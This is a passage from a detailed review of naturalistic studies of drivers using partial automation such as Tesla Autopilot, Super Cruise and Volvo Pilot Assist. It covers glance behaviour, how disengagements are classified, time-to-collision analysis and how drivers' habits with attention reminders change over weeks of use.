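| Share of time off road | 4 seconds ÷ 30 seconds | 13% |
| Mean off-road glance duration | 4 seconds ÷ 3 glances | 1.3 seconds |
| Off-road glances over two seconds | 1 ÷ 3 | 33% |
| Transitions from the road that go to the screen | 2 ÷ 3 | 67% |

These measures can give conflicting results. Ten glances of 0.4 seconds and one of 4 seconds give the same share of time off road, but a driver is much more likely to miss something during the 4-second glance. The results also depend on the rules for what counts as off road. If the mirror does not count, the mean off-road glance in the example rises from 1.3 to 1.75 seconds, even though the driver's behavior is the same.

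The way researchers clean the data also affects measured glance length. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) removed glances shorter than 0.12 seconds, which people cannot control, and filled in gaps of less than 0.3 seconds where the eye tracker had lost the driver's gaze. Both steps are reasonable, but they tend to raise the average glance length, so durations may not be comparable between studies.

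Drivers' shifts of gaze from one place to another can suggest what they are looking for. For example, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer (2023) found that drivers looked back and forth between the road and the instrument panel after Super Cruise switched itself off.

### The seconds around a disengagement

*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) began a series of MIT studies of drivers who switched Autopilot off themselves. The same four researchers then published *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), a statistical model of where such drivers looked, using 290 driver-initiated disengagements on motorways. These were everyday moments, none involving a critical situation, whereas the 2019 paper examined tricky situations.

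The researchers had the location and length of each glance before the disengagement, with Autopilot steering, and after it, with the driver steering. They analysed these with Bayesian generalised linear mixed models. In simplified form, such a model of glance duration looks like this:

**log(duration) = average for the area looked at + effect of Autopilot + the driver's own tendency + random variation**

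The logarithm is useful because most glances are short and a few are very long. The third term makes the model "mixed". Some people take long glances whether or not Autopilot is on, and without this term a driver with many disengagements could distort the estimate for everyone. Because the model is "Bayesian", it gives a range of values with a probability for each, which shows how uncertain the estimates are. A second model gives the probability that a glance at one area is followed by a glance at another. The researchers simulated a driver's glances by repeatedly drawing the next area from this second model and a duration from the first. The simulated patterns matched the recorded ones.

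Off-road glances were longer with Autopilot on. Drivers made fewer driving-related glances, and their most frequent and longest glances were downwards or at the centre of the dashboard, for reasons unrelated to driving. Of those glances, 22 percent lasted more than two seconds. Ebel and colleagues, summarising the paper, report that the mean glance was 0.3 seconds longer than in manual driving and that the proportion over two seconds was 425 percent higher. If that increase applies to the same type of glance, about 4 percent lasted more than two seconds in manual driving.

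Drivers did not make up for this by looking at the road for longer between glances away. Their glances at the road were about as long with Autopilot on as off.

Comparing the same driver on the same road seconds apart removes most of the differences between motorways and town streets that distort other comparisons. But a driver who takes over usually has a reason, such as an exit or a lane change, and will look at the road and mirrors more than she would in ordinary manual driving. Some of the difference in where drivers look may therefore come from the manoeuvre.

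*Visual attention and steering wheel control* answers part of this objection. The researchers studied 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing motorways and coded where they looked and whether they held the wheel as they switched Autopilot on, during steady use, and as they switched it off. Immediately after drivers switched Autopilot on, glances down and at the centre of the dashboard rose above 18 percent, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 percent. Both stayed at the higher level until shortly before Autopilot was disengaged.

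Mackworth's operators became less accurate as they tired, whereas these drivers changed their behaviour as soon as the car took over the steering. They seem to have decided that the road needed less of their attention, and breaks or shorter drives would not change that. If drivers become more attentive as they approach a disengagement, the 2019 paper's sample, which contains only disengagements, shows them when they are most attentive.

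A study of another make of car supports the main result. Ebel and colleagues analysed 10,139 periods of touchscreen use in Mercedes-Benz test cars. They left out any period in which the driver or the car changed the level of assistance, which avoids the problem of manoeuvres around a takeover. Glances at the screen were on average 12 percent longer with adaptive cruise control than in manual driving, and 20 percent longer when lane centring was also on. With both on, the odds of a glance lasting over two seconds were 3.6 times as high as in manual driving. If 4 percent of glances were that long in manual driving, about 13 percent would be with both systems on.

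The Mercedes drivers were employees, and only 714 of the periods involved both functions. Every period began after the driver had decided to use the screen. The change was still in the same direction as the one MIT found, although the drivers, cars and equipment were different. Virginia Tech had found no significant increase in non-driving activities or in the share of time drivers' eyes were off the road during them, but long glances can become more common without much change in either.

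Hand position is a poor measure of whether drivers are watching the road. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found two types of Autopilot driver, those who mostly kept their hands on the wheel and those who mostly did not. Hand position was unrelated to how drivers looked at and away from the road. A car that checks only for hands on the wheel could therefore warn attentive drivers unnecessarily and fail to warn distracted ones.

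### From glances to crashes

The two-second threshold comes from studies of crashes in manual driving. In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) used the 100-Car recordings to compare glances before crashes and near-crashes with glances during baseline driving. Looking away for more than two seconds in total at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash, while brief glances to check the surroundings lowered it. Their measure adds up separate glances, so two 1.2-second glances close together would pass the threshold, although neither would count as long in the MIT analysis.

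This doubling does not necessarily apply to Autopilot. In a car without assistance, a driver who looks down for two seconds may drift out of her lane or fail to brake for slowing traffic. Autopilot usually prevents both, so the same glance may be less dangerous. But the driver still has to watch for the hazards Autopilot does not handle, and she may need longer to work out what is happening if she has not been steering. The 2021 paper, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *MIT Study on Tesla Autopilot Users Highlights Eye Patterns* (2021), leaves open how much attention an Autopilot driver needs to be as safe as someone in a conventional car.

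The two MIT results are therefore compatible. A driver can look at the screen for longer on easy stretches and still take over before places where she knows Autopilot struggles. She cannot prepare for a hazard she has no reason to expect, and a rough calculation shows how rarely such a hazard would coincide with a long glance.

Suppose a driver looks at the screen twice a minute, and that 22 percent of these glances last three seconds while the rest last no more than one. A hazard that appears during the first two seconds of a long glance will go unseen for more than a second. With about 26 long glances an hour, these two-second periods add up to 53 seconds, or 1.5 percent of her driving time. If a sudden hazard that Autopilot cannot handle appears every 2,000 miles, she would respond late about once in every 136,000 miles. If only 4 percent of her glances were long, as in manual driving,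 she would respond late once in every 750,000 miles.

In this example, Autopilot makes late responses more than five times as common, but a study of 112,500 miles would have a 44 percent chance of finding none. The example uses an invented frequency of hazards and assumes that they are as likely when the driver looks away as when she watches the road. Real drivers choose when to look away, which would lower the rates of late responses both with and without Autopilot. To measure the real rates, researchers would have to find hazards in the video of the road ahead, whether or not the driver took over, and do the same for manual driving on similar roads. At the rate in the example, they would need about 1.4 million Autopilot miles to see ten late responses.

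## Who ended the assistance: classifying disengagements, 2020 to 2026

MIT's Tesla recordings contain roughly one disengagement for every six miles on Autopilot. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Driver response and recovery following automation initiated disengagement in real-world hands-free driving*, counted 265 disengagements in 5,514 miles with Cadillac's Super Cruise, or one every 21 miles. This difference doesn't show that Super Cruise is more reliable, because the Tesla figure includes every time a driver braked for an exit, while the Super Cruise figure covers only the times the system itself ended the assistance. To compare such counts, researchers first have to sort the disengagements by who caused them, why, and how much assistance was still running afterwards.

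### Three questions about each disengagement

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control by whether the change was required, who initiated it, and who was in control afterwards. This gives six types, three of which return control to the driver. In two of these, the driver takes over, either by choice, for example to enjoy a winding road, or because she has to, for example when the car is drifting towards a barrier. In the third, the system hands control back to her.

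After a disengagement, the driver and the car may still share control, because steering and speed are separate tasks. Lu and colleagues therefore describe driving as a set of states, defined by who is steering, who is controlling the speed and how closely the driver is monitoring. These states, unlike SAE International's levels, describe what the driver and the car are doing at a given moment. If the car stops steering but still keeps its distance from the car ahead, it has moved from one assisted state to another, and the driver has taken back only the steering.

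The hardest question to answer from a recording is whether a disengagement was necessary. If a driver brakes because she thinks the car won't stop in time, nobody can observe what it would have done if she hadn't. It is safer to record what prompted her to brake, such as a queue ahead, and leave open whether she had to.

### From a signal to a label

Researchers have used different methods to find and classify disengagements. Together, these methods suggest a procedure with five steps:

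1. Search the car's signals for each moment when steering assistance, speed control or both switched off.
2. Find the driver's first input, such as pressing the brake, turning the wheel or pressing the cancel button, and note how long before or after the switch-off it came.
3. Check whether the car issued a request to take over, and whether the request came before the driver's input.
4. Watch the video from several seconds before the switch-off to several seconds after it.
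5. Label who initiated the disengagement, the apparent reason, and what was still on afterwards. Use "unclear" where the evidence does not settle the matter.

The table applies the procedure to five invented disengagements on the hypothetical commuter's route.

| What the video shows | First driver input | Request to take over | Still on | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She leaves at her exit | Brake, 0.1 seconds before | None | Nothing | Driver-initiated, planned |
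| The car nears a queue without slowing | Brake, 0.1 seconds before | None | Nothing | Driver-initiated, corrective |
| Lane markings end at roadworks | Wheel, 1.5 seconds after | Yes | Cruise control | System-initiated, operating conditions |
| She looks at her phone through several attention reminders | Wheel, 2 seconds after | Yes | Nothing | System-initiated, driver's behaviour |
| A reminder tells her to hold the wheel, and she turns it too far | Wheel, 0.1 seconds before | None | Cruise control | Unclear |

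The first two disengagements look the same in the signals, and only the video shows that one was routine and the other was a response to a possible failure. In the last, the driver ended the steering assistance with her hand while responding to a reminder from the car, but she was trying to keep it on. Classifying this as driver-initiated would therefore misrepresent her intention, even though it correctly describes the mechanism. An analyst can record both the mechanism and the intention, and keep such cases out of the totals for the other classes.

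Researchers also have to decide what counts as a disengagement. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 204.9 hours of driving by 173 volunteers. It treats the car as assisted if either steering assistance or cruise control is on, and it ignores very brief changes. Under this rule, the roadworks in the table would not count as a disengagement, because cruise control stayed on. This choice affects many events. Before filtering, the main BATON recordings contained 2,224 moments when the last of the assistance ended, and steering and speed control switched off together in only 244 of them.

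Definitions of the driver's input also vary. According to *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, one researcher says a takeover starts when the driver's hands and feet return to the controls. Another counts a takeover as successful once the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake more than 10 percent of the way. A driver who grips the wheel on a straight road meets the first definition but not yet the second.

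Reasonable rules can classify the same disengagement differently. If a driver accelerates so hard that cruise control could no longer brake in time, Super Cruise issues a takeover request. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer count the disengagement as system-initiated because the request came from the car. An analyst who went by the first input would classify it as driver-initiated.

### Most disengagements are ordinary

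Drivers end the assistance themselves far more often than the system does, but most researchers have studied system-initiated takeovers, as *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) points out. This is partly because of simulators, where an experimenter can issue the same takeover request to every participant and time the responses, but cannot easily recreate drivers' own reasons for taking over, such as wanting to leave a motorway.

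*Takeover Context Matters* (Yang, McKerral and colleagues, 2023) examined 739 takeovers in MIT's recordings of eight Super Cruise drivers and eight Autopilot drivers, all men. It grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the assistance ended. In 63 percent, the car was travelling at motorway speed and hardly changed speed or direction. In about 40 percent, the driver left the motorway within a minute.

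Even hard braking often had a routine cause. In 52 of the 214 Super Cruise takeovers, the driver braked at up to about 0.5 g, close to the thresholds that Virginia Tech used to search for near-crashes. Yang and colleagues link many of these takeovers to a nearby exit or to slow traffic that the driver could anticipate. When an exit followed, it came an average of 15 seconds after the takeover, compared with 30 seconds for gentle takeovers. Classifying takeovers by deceleration alone would therefore have mislabeled some of these as responses to a system failure.

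### When Super Cruise switched itself off

The 14 people in the Super Cruise study came from the Boston area. Each borrowed a Cadillac CT6 from MIT for a month between April 2018 and May 2019. Software searched the cars' signals for requests that the driver take over immediately, and trained coders checked each one by watching the ten seconds before and after it.

The number of disengagements per driver ranged from 0 to 52, with an average of 19. The driver with 52 accounted for a fifth of the total, so the overall rate of one every 21 miles does not describe a typical driver. Three-quarters of the disengagements happened in daylight and 91 percent on dry roads. Roadworks and tunnels, which are obvious limits for such a system, accounted for only 3.4 percent.

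The researchers analysed 187 disengagements in which the driver's eyes and hands were visible and Super Cruise had been on for at least ten seconds. In 89 percent, adaptive cruise control stayed on and the driver had to resume only the steering. In the other 11 percent, the driver had to take over steering and speed control at once. A plain count of disengagements does not distinguish between these two very different demands on the driver.

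*Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, a conference paper by Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, describes in detail where the same drivers looked.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at the road (five seconds each side) | 83% | 68% |
| Glances at the instrument panel (five seconds each side) | 8% | 27% |
| Shifts of gaze, all events (ten seconds each side) | 845 | 1,218 |
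| Length of long glances at the road (ten seconds each side) | 6.6 seconds | 1.8 seconds |

("Long" here means the 85th percentile, the length that 15 percent of glances exceed.)

Drivers looked at the road less just after they became responsible for steering. Gershon and colleagues think the drivers were checking the panel to find out what had happened. This seems right, because glances towards laps and the centre screen became rarer at the same time, which suggests that drivers had dropped whatever else they were doing. They took about 1.5 seconds to get their hands back on the wheel, but their attention to the road began to recover only after about six seconds. A display that explained the disengagement at a glance might shorten that period, but the study did not compare displays.

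Before the disengagements, drivers had both hands off the wheel 78 percent of the time, which Super Cruise permits. Drivers with no hands on the wheel took over in 2.4 seconds, and those with at least one hand on it in 1.8 seconds. The researchers timed this from the request until the driver was steering firmly enough for the car's signals to register it. Russell and colleagues reported 1.79 seconds, but they stopped timing when a hand touched the wheel, so the two studies' times are not comparable.

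At 65 mph, a car travels 57 feet in the extra 0.6 seconds, but Super Cruise keeps steering until the driver takes over. The delay would matter most if the system could no longer detect the lane. Part of the difference may also reflect the road, since drivers chose when to take their hands off and probably did so on easier stretches.

### The reasons drivers give

Recordings can show that a driver braked, but researchers may have to ask the driver why. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users about Autopilot and FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving that also worked on ordinary streets.

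Many of the reasons were unrelated to an imminent failure. Some people switched the system off because they were in a hurry and it drove too cautiously, or because they enjoyed driving. Others switched it off when they were tired because they found supervising FSD Beta more demanding than driving. "I don't want to babysit the car," one said. People also took over to spare their passengers or to avoid annoying the driver behind. One woman switched FSD Beta off near a pedestrian because she feared being seen making a clumsy turn, although she thought the car probably would not hit anyone.

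Other drivers stepped in because they expected the car to make a mistake, such as turning across oncoming traffic. Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary. When traffic slowed suddenly, one driver stopped the car himself about 80 percent of the time because it braked later than he would have, although he was "pretty sure it would stop".

Interviewees also said the system switched itself off when snow covered the cameras, lane markings disappeared, or the driver went above about 80 mph. Sometimes it switched off because it failed to detect a hand resting on the wheel, or for reasons nobody knew. Several interviewees had ended the assistance by accident when they nudged the wheel to prove they were paying attention, as in the unclear case in the table.

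The interviews provide a good list of reasons for disengagement but cannot show how common each one is. Participants came from online Tesla communities, 91 percent were men, and they mostly described events from memory, although a few had video. One researcher coded the interviews, and some of the categories are debatable. For example, the study lists sudden, unexplained braking as a cause of system-initiated disengagements, although interviewees described switching the system off themselves after it happened.

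Many of these reasons, such as embarrassment or a late start for work, would leave little trace in a video of the road. Tests with BATON are consistent with this. Wang and colleagues tested whether software could predict takeovers from vehicle signals and video of both the road and the driver. The predictions were good when the software could use the driver's first movements of the controls, but little better than guessing when the researchers withheld these and ended each clip before the driver acted. Better software might find signs that these models missed, but for now a reviewer's label for a driver's motive is partly a guess. Asking drivers for their reasons soon after each trip would help.

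### ADAS-TO and its 16,446 takeovers

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes ADAS-TO, the largest collection of disengagements that researchers can request. It contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the disengagement in the middle, and combines road video with the car's signals.

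The recordings come from cars with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners run on a device behind the windscreen. About two-thirds of the clips came from cars in which openpilot only recorded while the factory system drove, and the rest from cars that openpilot was driving.

Wang and Zhou sorted the clips according to what was happening on the road.

| Situation | Clips | Share |
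|---|---|---|
| Staying in lane or following another car | 6,329 | 38% |
| Turning, mostly at junctions | 4,192 | 25% |
| Stopping for a traffic light or stop sign | 3,090 | 19% |
| Changing lane, merging or leaving the road | 2,581 | 16% |
| Unusual or unclear | 254 | 2% |

In 60 percent of the clips, the driver was making a manoeuvre that most assistance systems don't handle. The researchers excluded these because braking for a red light, for example, doesn't show how well the car was following traffic. They also excluded the unclear cases and, after a final check, kept 6,206 clips from the first group. Their results therefore describe only takeovers during otherwise continuous driving, a minority of the total.

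Even this sorting involved judgement. When members of the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, their labels matched the originals for 79.4 percent of the clips, with a kappa of 0.53. The 100-Car study's kappa was higher, at 0.65, but turning and changing lanes are easier to see than a driver's motive.

### Acting before the switch

For each of the 6,206 takeovers in which the driver braked or steered, the researchers calculated how long she had been acting when the assistance ended:

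**lead time = time of disengagement − time of first braking or steering**

The result was positive, meaning the driver acted first, in 65.6 percent of cases, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. In most cars, pressing the brake switches the assistance off, so a lead this short mainly reflects how quickly the car registers the pedal.

Lead times alone cannot establish that drivers initiated 65.6 percent of these disengagements and systems the rest. If a driver presses the cancel button and then steers, the lead time is negative even though the driver ended the assistance. A driver who responds to a system's request by braking before the system disengages has a positive lead time, although the system initiated the change. When two signals are less than a tenth of a second apart, a small timing error can also reverse their order. Wang and Zhou acknowledge that the timing of inputs does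 not always identify who caused a disengagement.

A smaller set covers 308 disengagements that happened while the car was closing on the vehicle ahead. The driver braked first in 209, steered first in 18 and pressed the accelerator first in 15. The other 66, or 21 percent, remain uncertain because the signals showed either no driver input at all or none in the last two seconds before the switch-off. Some of these drivers may have used a button, and in other cases the system may have switched itself off.

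### Why the margin keeps shrinking

Time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, is defined only while the gap is shrinking. Wang and Zhou found 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance ended. In 78.5 percent of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance ended than in the five seconds before.

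Simple arithmetic produces much the same pattern even if taking over did not make matters worse. Suppose a driver is 120 feet behind a slower car and closing at 20 feet per second when the assistance ends. She needs a second to start slowing the car, then brakes moderately, reducing the closing speed by 8 feet per second every second.

| Seconds after disengagement | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
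|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 feet | 20 feet per second | 6 seconds |
| 1 | 100 feet | 20 feet per second | 5 seconds |
| 2 | 84 feet | 12 feet per second | 7 seconds |

Her lowest margin comes one second after the takeover, although she responded sensibly. At a constant closing speed, time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when the difference in braking between the two cars exceeds a threshold:

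**braking needed = closing speed² ÷ gap**

At one second, that is 20² ÷ 100, or 4 feet per second squared, and she brakes twice as hard. In the recordings where drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, close to the one second in the example. The researchers warn against treating the 1.2 seconds as a reaction time, since it also depends on the brakes and the car ahead.

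The 78.5 percent figure also can't show whether the drivers were right to take over, because nobody knows what the car would have done if they had left the assistance on. But the finding shows that a conflict often continues after the driver takes over, so researchers who stop measuring when the assistance is switched off will often miss the most dangerous moment.

The recordings also give some evidence about why drivers stepped in. Wang and Zhou used what drivers did after taking over to model how people brake, then estimated how a human would have approached the same vehicle. Drivers were more likely to end the assistance when the car was closing faster, relative to the gap, than the model predicted. This fits the case of the Tesla owner who stopped the car himself because it braked later than he would. But the effect was modest, and adding this measure to a model that already included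 speed and closing rate barely improved the predictions.

In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, 323 involved closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of those 323, the recorded signals did not show that vehicle, showed it late or did not match the video. A sensor fault could explain this, but the factory system may have detected the vehicle without the recorder showing it.

### What openpilot volunteers can show

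Like MIT's Tesla volunteers, people who fit their own driver-assistance device and share the recordings are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. Their contributions are also uneven, both in ADAS-TO and in BATON, which draws on the same community. In BATON, five of the 150 drivers in the main analysis supplied 31 percent of the hours, while 80 supplied less than half an hour each. A few people's habits could therefore dominate any total, although Wang and Zhou found a similar link between closing speed and disengagement after leaving out the five most prolific drivers.

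ADAS-TO's clips have no video of the driver, so they cannot show whether the driver was watching the road before taking over. They also cover only the seconds around each disengagement, not the hours of assisted driving in between, so researchers cannot use them to calculate takeovers per mile.

### What a low disengagement rate can mean

A disengagement rate is hard to interpret even with the miles included. Suppose a driver ends the assistance 12 times in 100 miles, four times for exits and eight times because she thinks the car is handling a situation badly. There were ten such situations in total, and she left the other two to the system. The table shows three ways her rate could fall by half.

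| Case | Planned disengagements | Situations handled badly | Driver steps in | Total disengagements | Left to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 2 |
| Better system | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| More trusting driver | 4 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Easier roads | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

The better system and the more trusting driver produce the same rate and number of corrective disengagements, but the trusting driver leaves the system to deal with 16 times as many situations that it handles badly. Sorting disengagements by cause would identify the case with easier roads, because planned disengagements also fall then, but it would not distinguish the other two from each other.

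Disengagement figures depend partly on where and how much people use a system. One FSD Beta user reported a disengagement every quarter of a mile on a drive into town, where Super Cruise would not have switched on. Super Cruise drove 21 miles per system-initiated disengagement, partly because it works only on mapped motorways. Among people who borrowed the same model of car, disengagements ranged from 0 to 52, partly because some drove further with the system on. Their routes and habits probably account for much of the remaining difference.

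A list of disengagements omits the situations that a driver leaves to the system, a gap that also weakened MIT's 2019 Autopilot study. To tell whether the system is better or the driver just trusts it more, researchers have to search recordings of uninterrupted assistance for late braking or drifting within the lane, and check where the driver was looking at the time. Comparing the same drivers on the same roads before and after a software update would also help, if researchers account for trust growing over the same period.

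## How drivers change over weeks and months of use, 2021 to 2025

How a driver uses a driver-assistance system in the first week is a poor predictor of her later habits. She may switch it on out of curiosity, watch it closely because she doesn't trust it yet, and look down to find the right button. A month later she may use it less, watch it less closely and find the buttons by touch. Researchers who record only the first week could overestimate both how much she will use the system and how closely she will supervise it.

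Recording the same people for longer helps show how drivers change only if researchers compare each driver with herself. For example, two drivers might use their phones for 5 percent and 25 percent of the time the car is steering. If each uses the system for ten hours in the first week, their combined figure is 15 percent. If the first driver loses interest and uses it for only two hours in the fourth week, while the second still uses it for ten, the combined figure rises to 22 percent. The drivers seem to have grown careless, although neither one's phone habits have changed.

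### Ten drivers in a Volvo

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, studied inattention, which they call disengagement, in ten volunteers who each borrowed a Volvo S90 from MIT. The car's Level 2 system, Pilot Assist, requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. As the weeks passed, drivers became more likely to operate a phone or take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, they were about as distracted as in manual driving, or less.

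Corrected figures from this trial show that drivers were three times as likely to show signs of distraction after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as in manual driving. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported the best-known figures, which were more than twice as likely and 12 times as likely. The researchers later found errors in the coding of the Volvo video and recoded all of it. They also dropped ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque, whose data had not gone through the same checks.

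*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) analysed the ten Volvo drivers again, along with 19 others, and its figures show that these ratios are based on little driving. The ten drivers' usable motorway recordings contained only 1.6 hours with Pilot Assist on in the first two weeks and 1.0 hour in the last two. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 0.5 percent of that time in the first period and 6.2 percent in the second, or about half a minute and just under four minutes for all ten combined.

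In the 2024 analysis, an odds ratio of 17 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks of the study, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3 to 88. IIHS incorrectly describes the figure of 17 as a comparison with the start of the study. The odds ratio between the first two weeks and the last two is about 10.

### Three groups with the same car

The other 19 people drove the same two cars after Volvo had changed the software. Ten drove after the update that improved the lane centring, and nine after a second update that made the reminders to hold the wheel more insistent. The table shows how much of the time each group spent on activities that occupy the hands and eyes, such as eating, holding a phone or using the centre screen.

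| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | 12% | 6% | 17% | 19% | 2.6 |
| After the first update | 13% | 7% | 10% | 25% | 3.0 |
| After both updates | 15% | 32% | 19% | 34% | 25.9 |

Drivers in the first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but their distraction while using it then more than tripled. Drivers in the third group were doing something other than driving about a third of the time from the start. The 2021 paper reported that the first group operated their phones more in the later weeks, but phone use did not increase in either later group. The second group ate and groomed themselves, and the third often held a phone without operating it.

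The software updates may not explain why the last group was different, because the researchers had also recruited these drivers for their high motorway mileage and trained them with more emphasis on the system's benefits and less on its limits. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), Reagan accepts that the team could not attribute the differences to the updates.

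The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), puts more weight on how much the last group drove on roads where the system works well. The hours of use in the table support this. Over the whole month, the average driver in the first group had about 16 minutes of usable recording with Pilot Assist on, a total the average driver in the last group would have passed on the second day. If distraction grows with hours of use, the last group's distraction could have increased within a few days, too early for a comparison of two-week periods to detect.

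Some of the apparent change in the earlier groups may also reflect which drivers kept using the system. Reagan and colleagues think some drivers tried it cautiously and then gave it up, as the less distracted borrower did in the example above.

### Counting hours instead of weeks

*Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues, measured experience in hours. They reused Virginia Tech's recordings of 120 people who had borrowed cars, and kept the 82 who had used steering and speed assistance together for more than three hours. They divided each person's use into the first three hours, the next five, and everything after that.

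Across these phases, drivers became more likely to do things that SHRP 2 had linked to crashes, such as texting, when the assistance was on, and less likely when it was available but switched off. Russell and colleagues may have found no significant difference in the same recordings because they averaged over the whole month and counted every activity, including talking to passengers.

The opposite trends suggest that some drivers learned to save their messages for when the car was steering. If so, they may not have texted more in total, and the effect on safety depends on whether texting is less dangerous with the assistance on. However, the researchers limited this part of the analysis to moments when the driver looked away from the road, so it doesn't show how often drivers looked away.

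### From the first reminder to a lockout

Most Level 2 cars have attention reminders meant to limit such behaviour. These alerts tell the driver to look at the road or hold the wheel. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to Autopilot's reminders as they get used to them. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver was applying a turning force to the wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it went through four phases.

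| Phase | Display | Sound | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, flashing blue light, instruction to turn the wheel slightly | None | None |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| 3 | Light flashes faster still | Two short tones | None |
| 4 | Large red icon, notice that Autosteer is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | Slows down and locks the driver out |

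The first phase could last about 15 seconds and the second about ten. At 65 mph, a car travels more than a quarter of a mile in 15 seconds. Because the first phase is silent, a driver looking at her lap may not know it has begun. The car could also skip phases, and three times it went straight from the first to the last.

A lockout lasts until the end of the trip. If the driver responds before a lockout in a way the car accepts, such as nudging the wheel or turning one of its dials, the warning sequence ends and the driver can keep using Autopilot.

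### Fourteen newcomers to Autopilot

The participants, 12 men and two women, had never used partial automation. Each borrowed a Tesla Model 3 from MIT for a month. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. All but 72 of the reminders ended in the first phase.

| Week | Ended in first phase, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Went further, per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Lockouts |
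|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Drivers using Autopilot triggered 26 percent more first-phase reminders per mile in the fourth week than in the first, but 64 percent fewer reminders escalated beyond that phase. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned how long they could do something else before the reminders escalated. The rates are estimates from a model that gives each driver a separate starting level, so a change in who was using Autopilot would distort them less than it would a simple total.

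Annotators examined the ten seconds before each reminder, the reminder itself and the ten seconds after it. For reminders that ended in the first phase, the share of this time that drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by nine points, as did the share spent on activities unrelated to driving. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after a reminder ended.

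Drivers became about 0.4 seconds quicker at ending reminders to hold the wheel, but no quicker at putting a hand back on it. Those whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both the first week and the last. Drivers probably learned how hard to turn the wheel for the sensor to detect their hands. In the first week, they already had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80 percent of reminders but weren't turning it hard enough. By the fourth week, this share had fallen to 43 percent.

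By the end of the month, a reminder was therefore more likely to have gone to a driver with no hands on the wheel. Multiplying these percentages by the weekly rates suggests that reminders to such drivers rose nearly fourfold, from about 50 to 190 per 1,000 miles, while all first-phase reminders rose 26 percent. A manufacturer that counted only reminders, or only lockouts, would miss most of the change.

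Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. The fall from nine lockouts to one may therefore mostly reflect one person's learning. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds, which suggests they had not noticed or understood the message. Even so, the driver with 12 lockouts shows that some people will repeatedly ignore an alarm long enough for the car to slow down.

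The study covers only the time around reminders, so it cannot show whether drivers watched the road less over whole trips. It also has no manual driving for comparison, and annotators could not code glances for about a third of the first-phase reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses. The journal version (2025) reaches the same conclusions. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that drivers will learn to nudge the wheel if the car counts that as paying attention.

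### One day a week without assistance

University of Utah researchers made a better comparison in *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*, a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity. They followed 30 drivers new to the assistance for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen commuting day a week, they told participants not to use it. They compared this with another day in similar weather, when participants could choose. Annotators coding the drivers' behaviour taped over the assistance icons on their screens so that they would not expect more distraction when the system was on.

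Drivers texted more with the assistance on than during the stretches they chose to drive by hand, but not significantly more than on the days without it. Drivers tend to take over in heavy traffic, roadworks and bad weather, when they are also likely to put their phones away, so the first comparison makes the assistance look worse.

Participants used their phones more as the weeks went by, but the increase was similar with and without the assistance. Texting was exceptionally rare in the first week and roughly stable after that, perhaps because people behaved more carefully while the car and the cameras were new. The cars' warnings, most of which asked the driver to hold the wheel, became more frequent, as they did in the Tesla study. Participants' use of the assistance did not change significantly.

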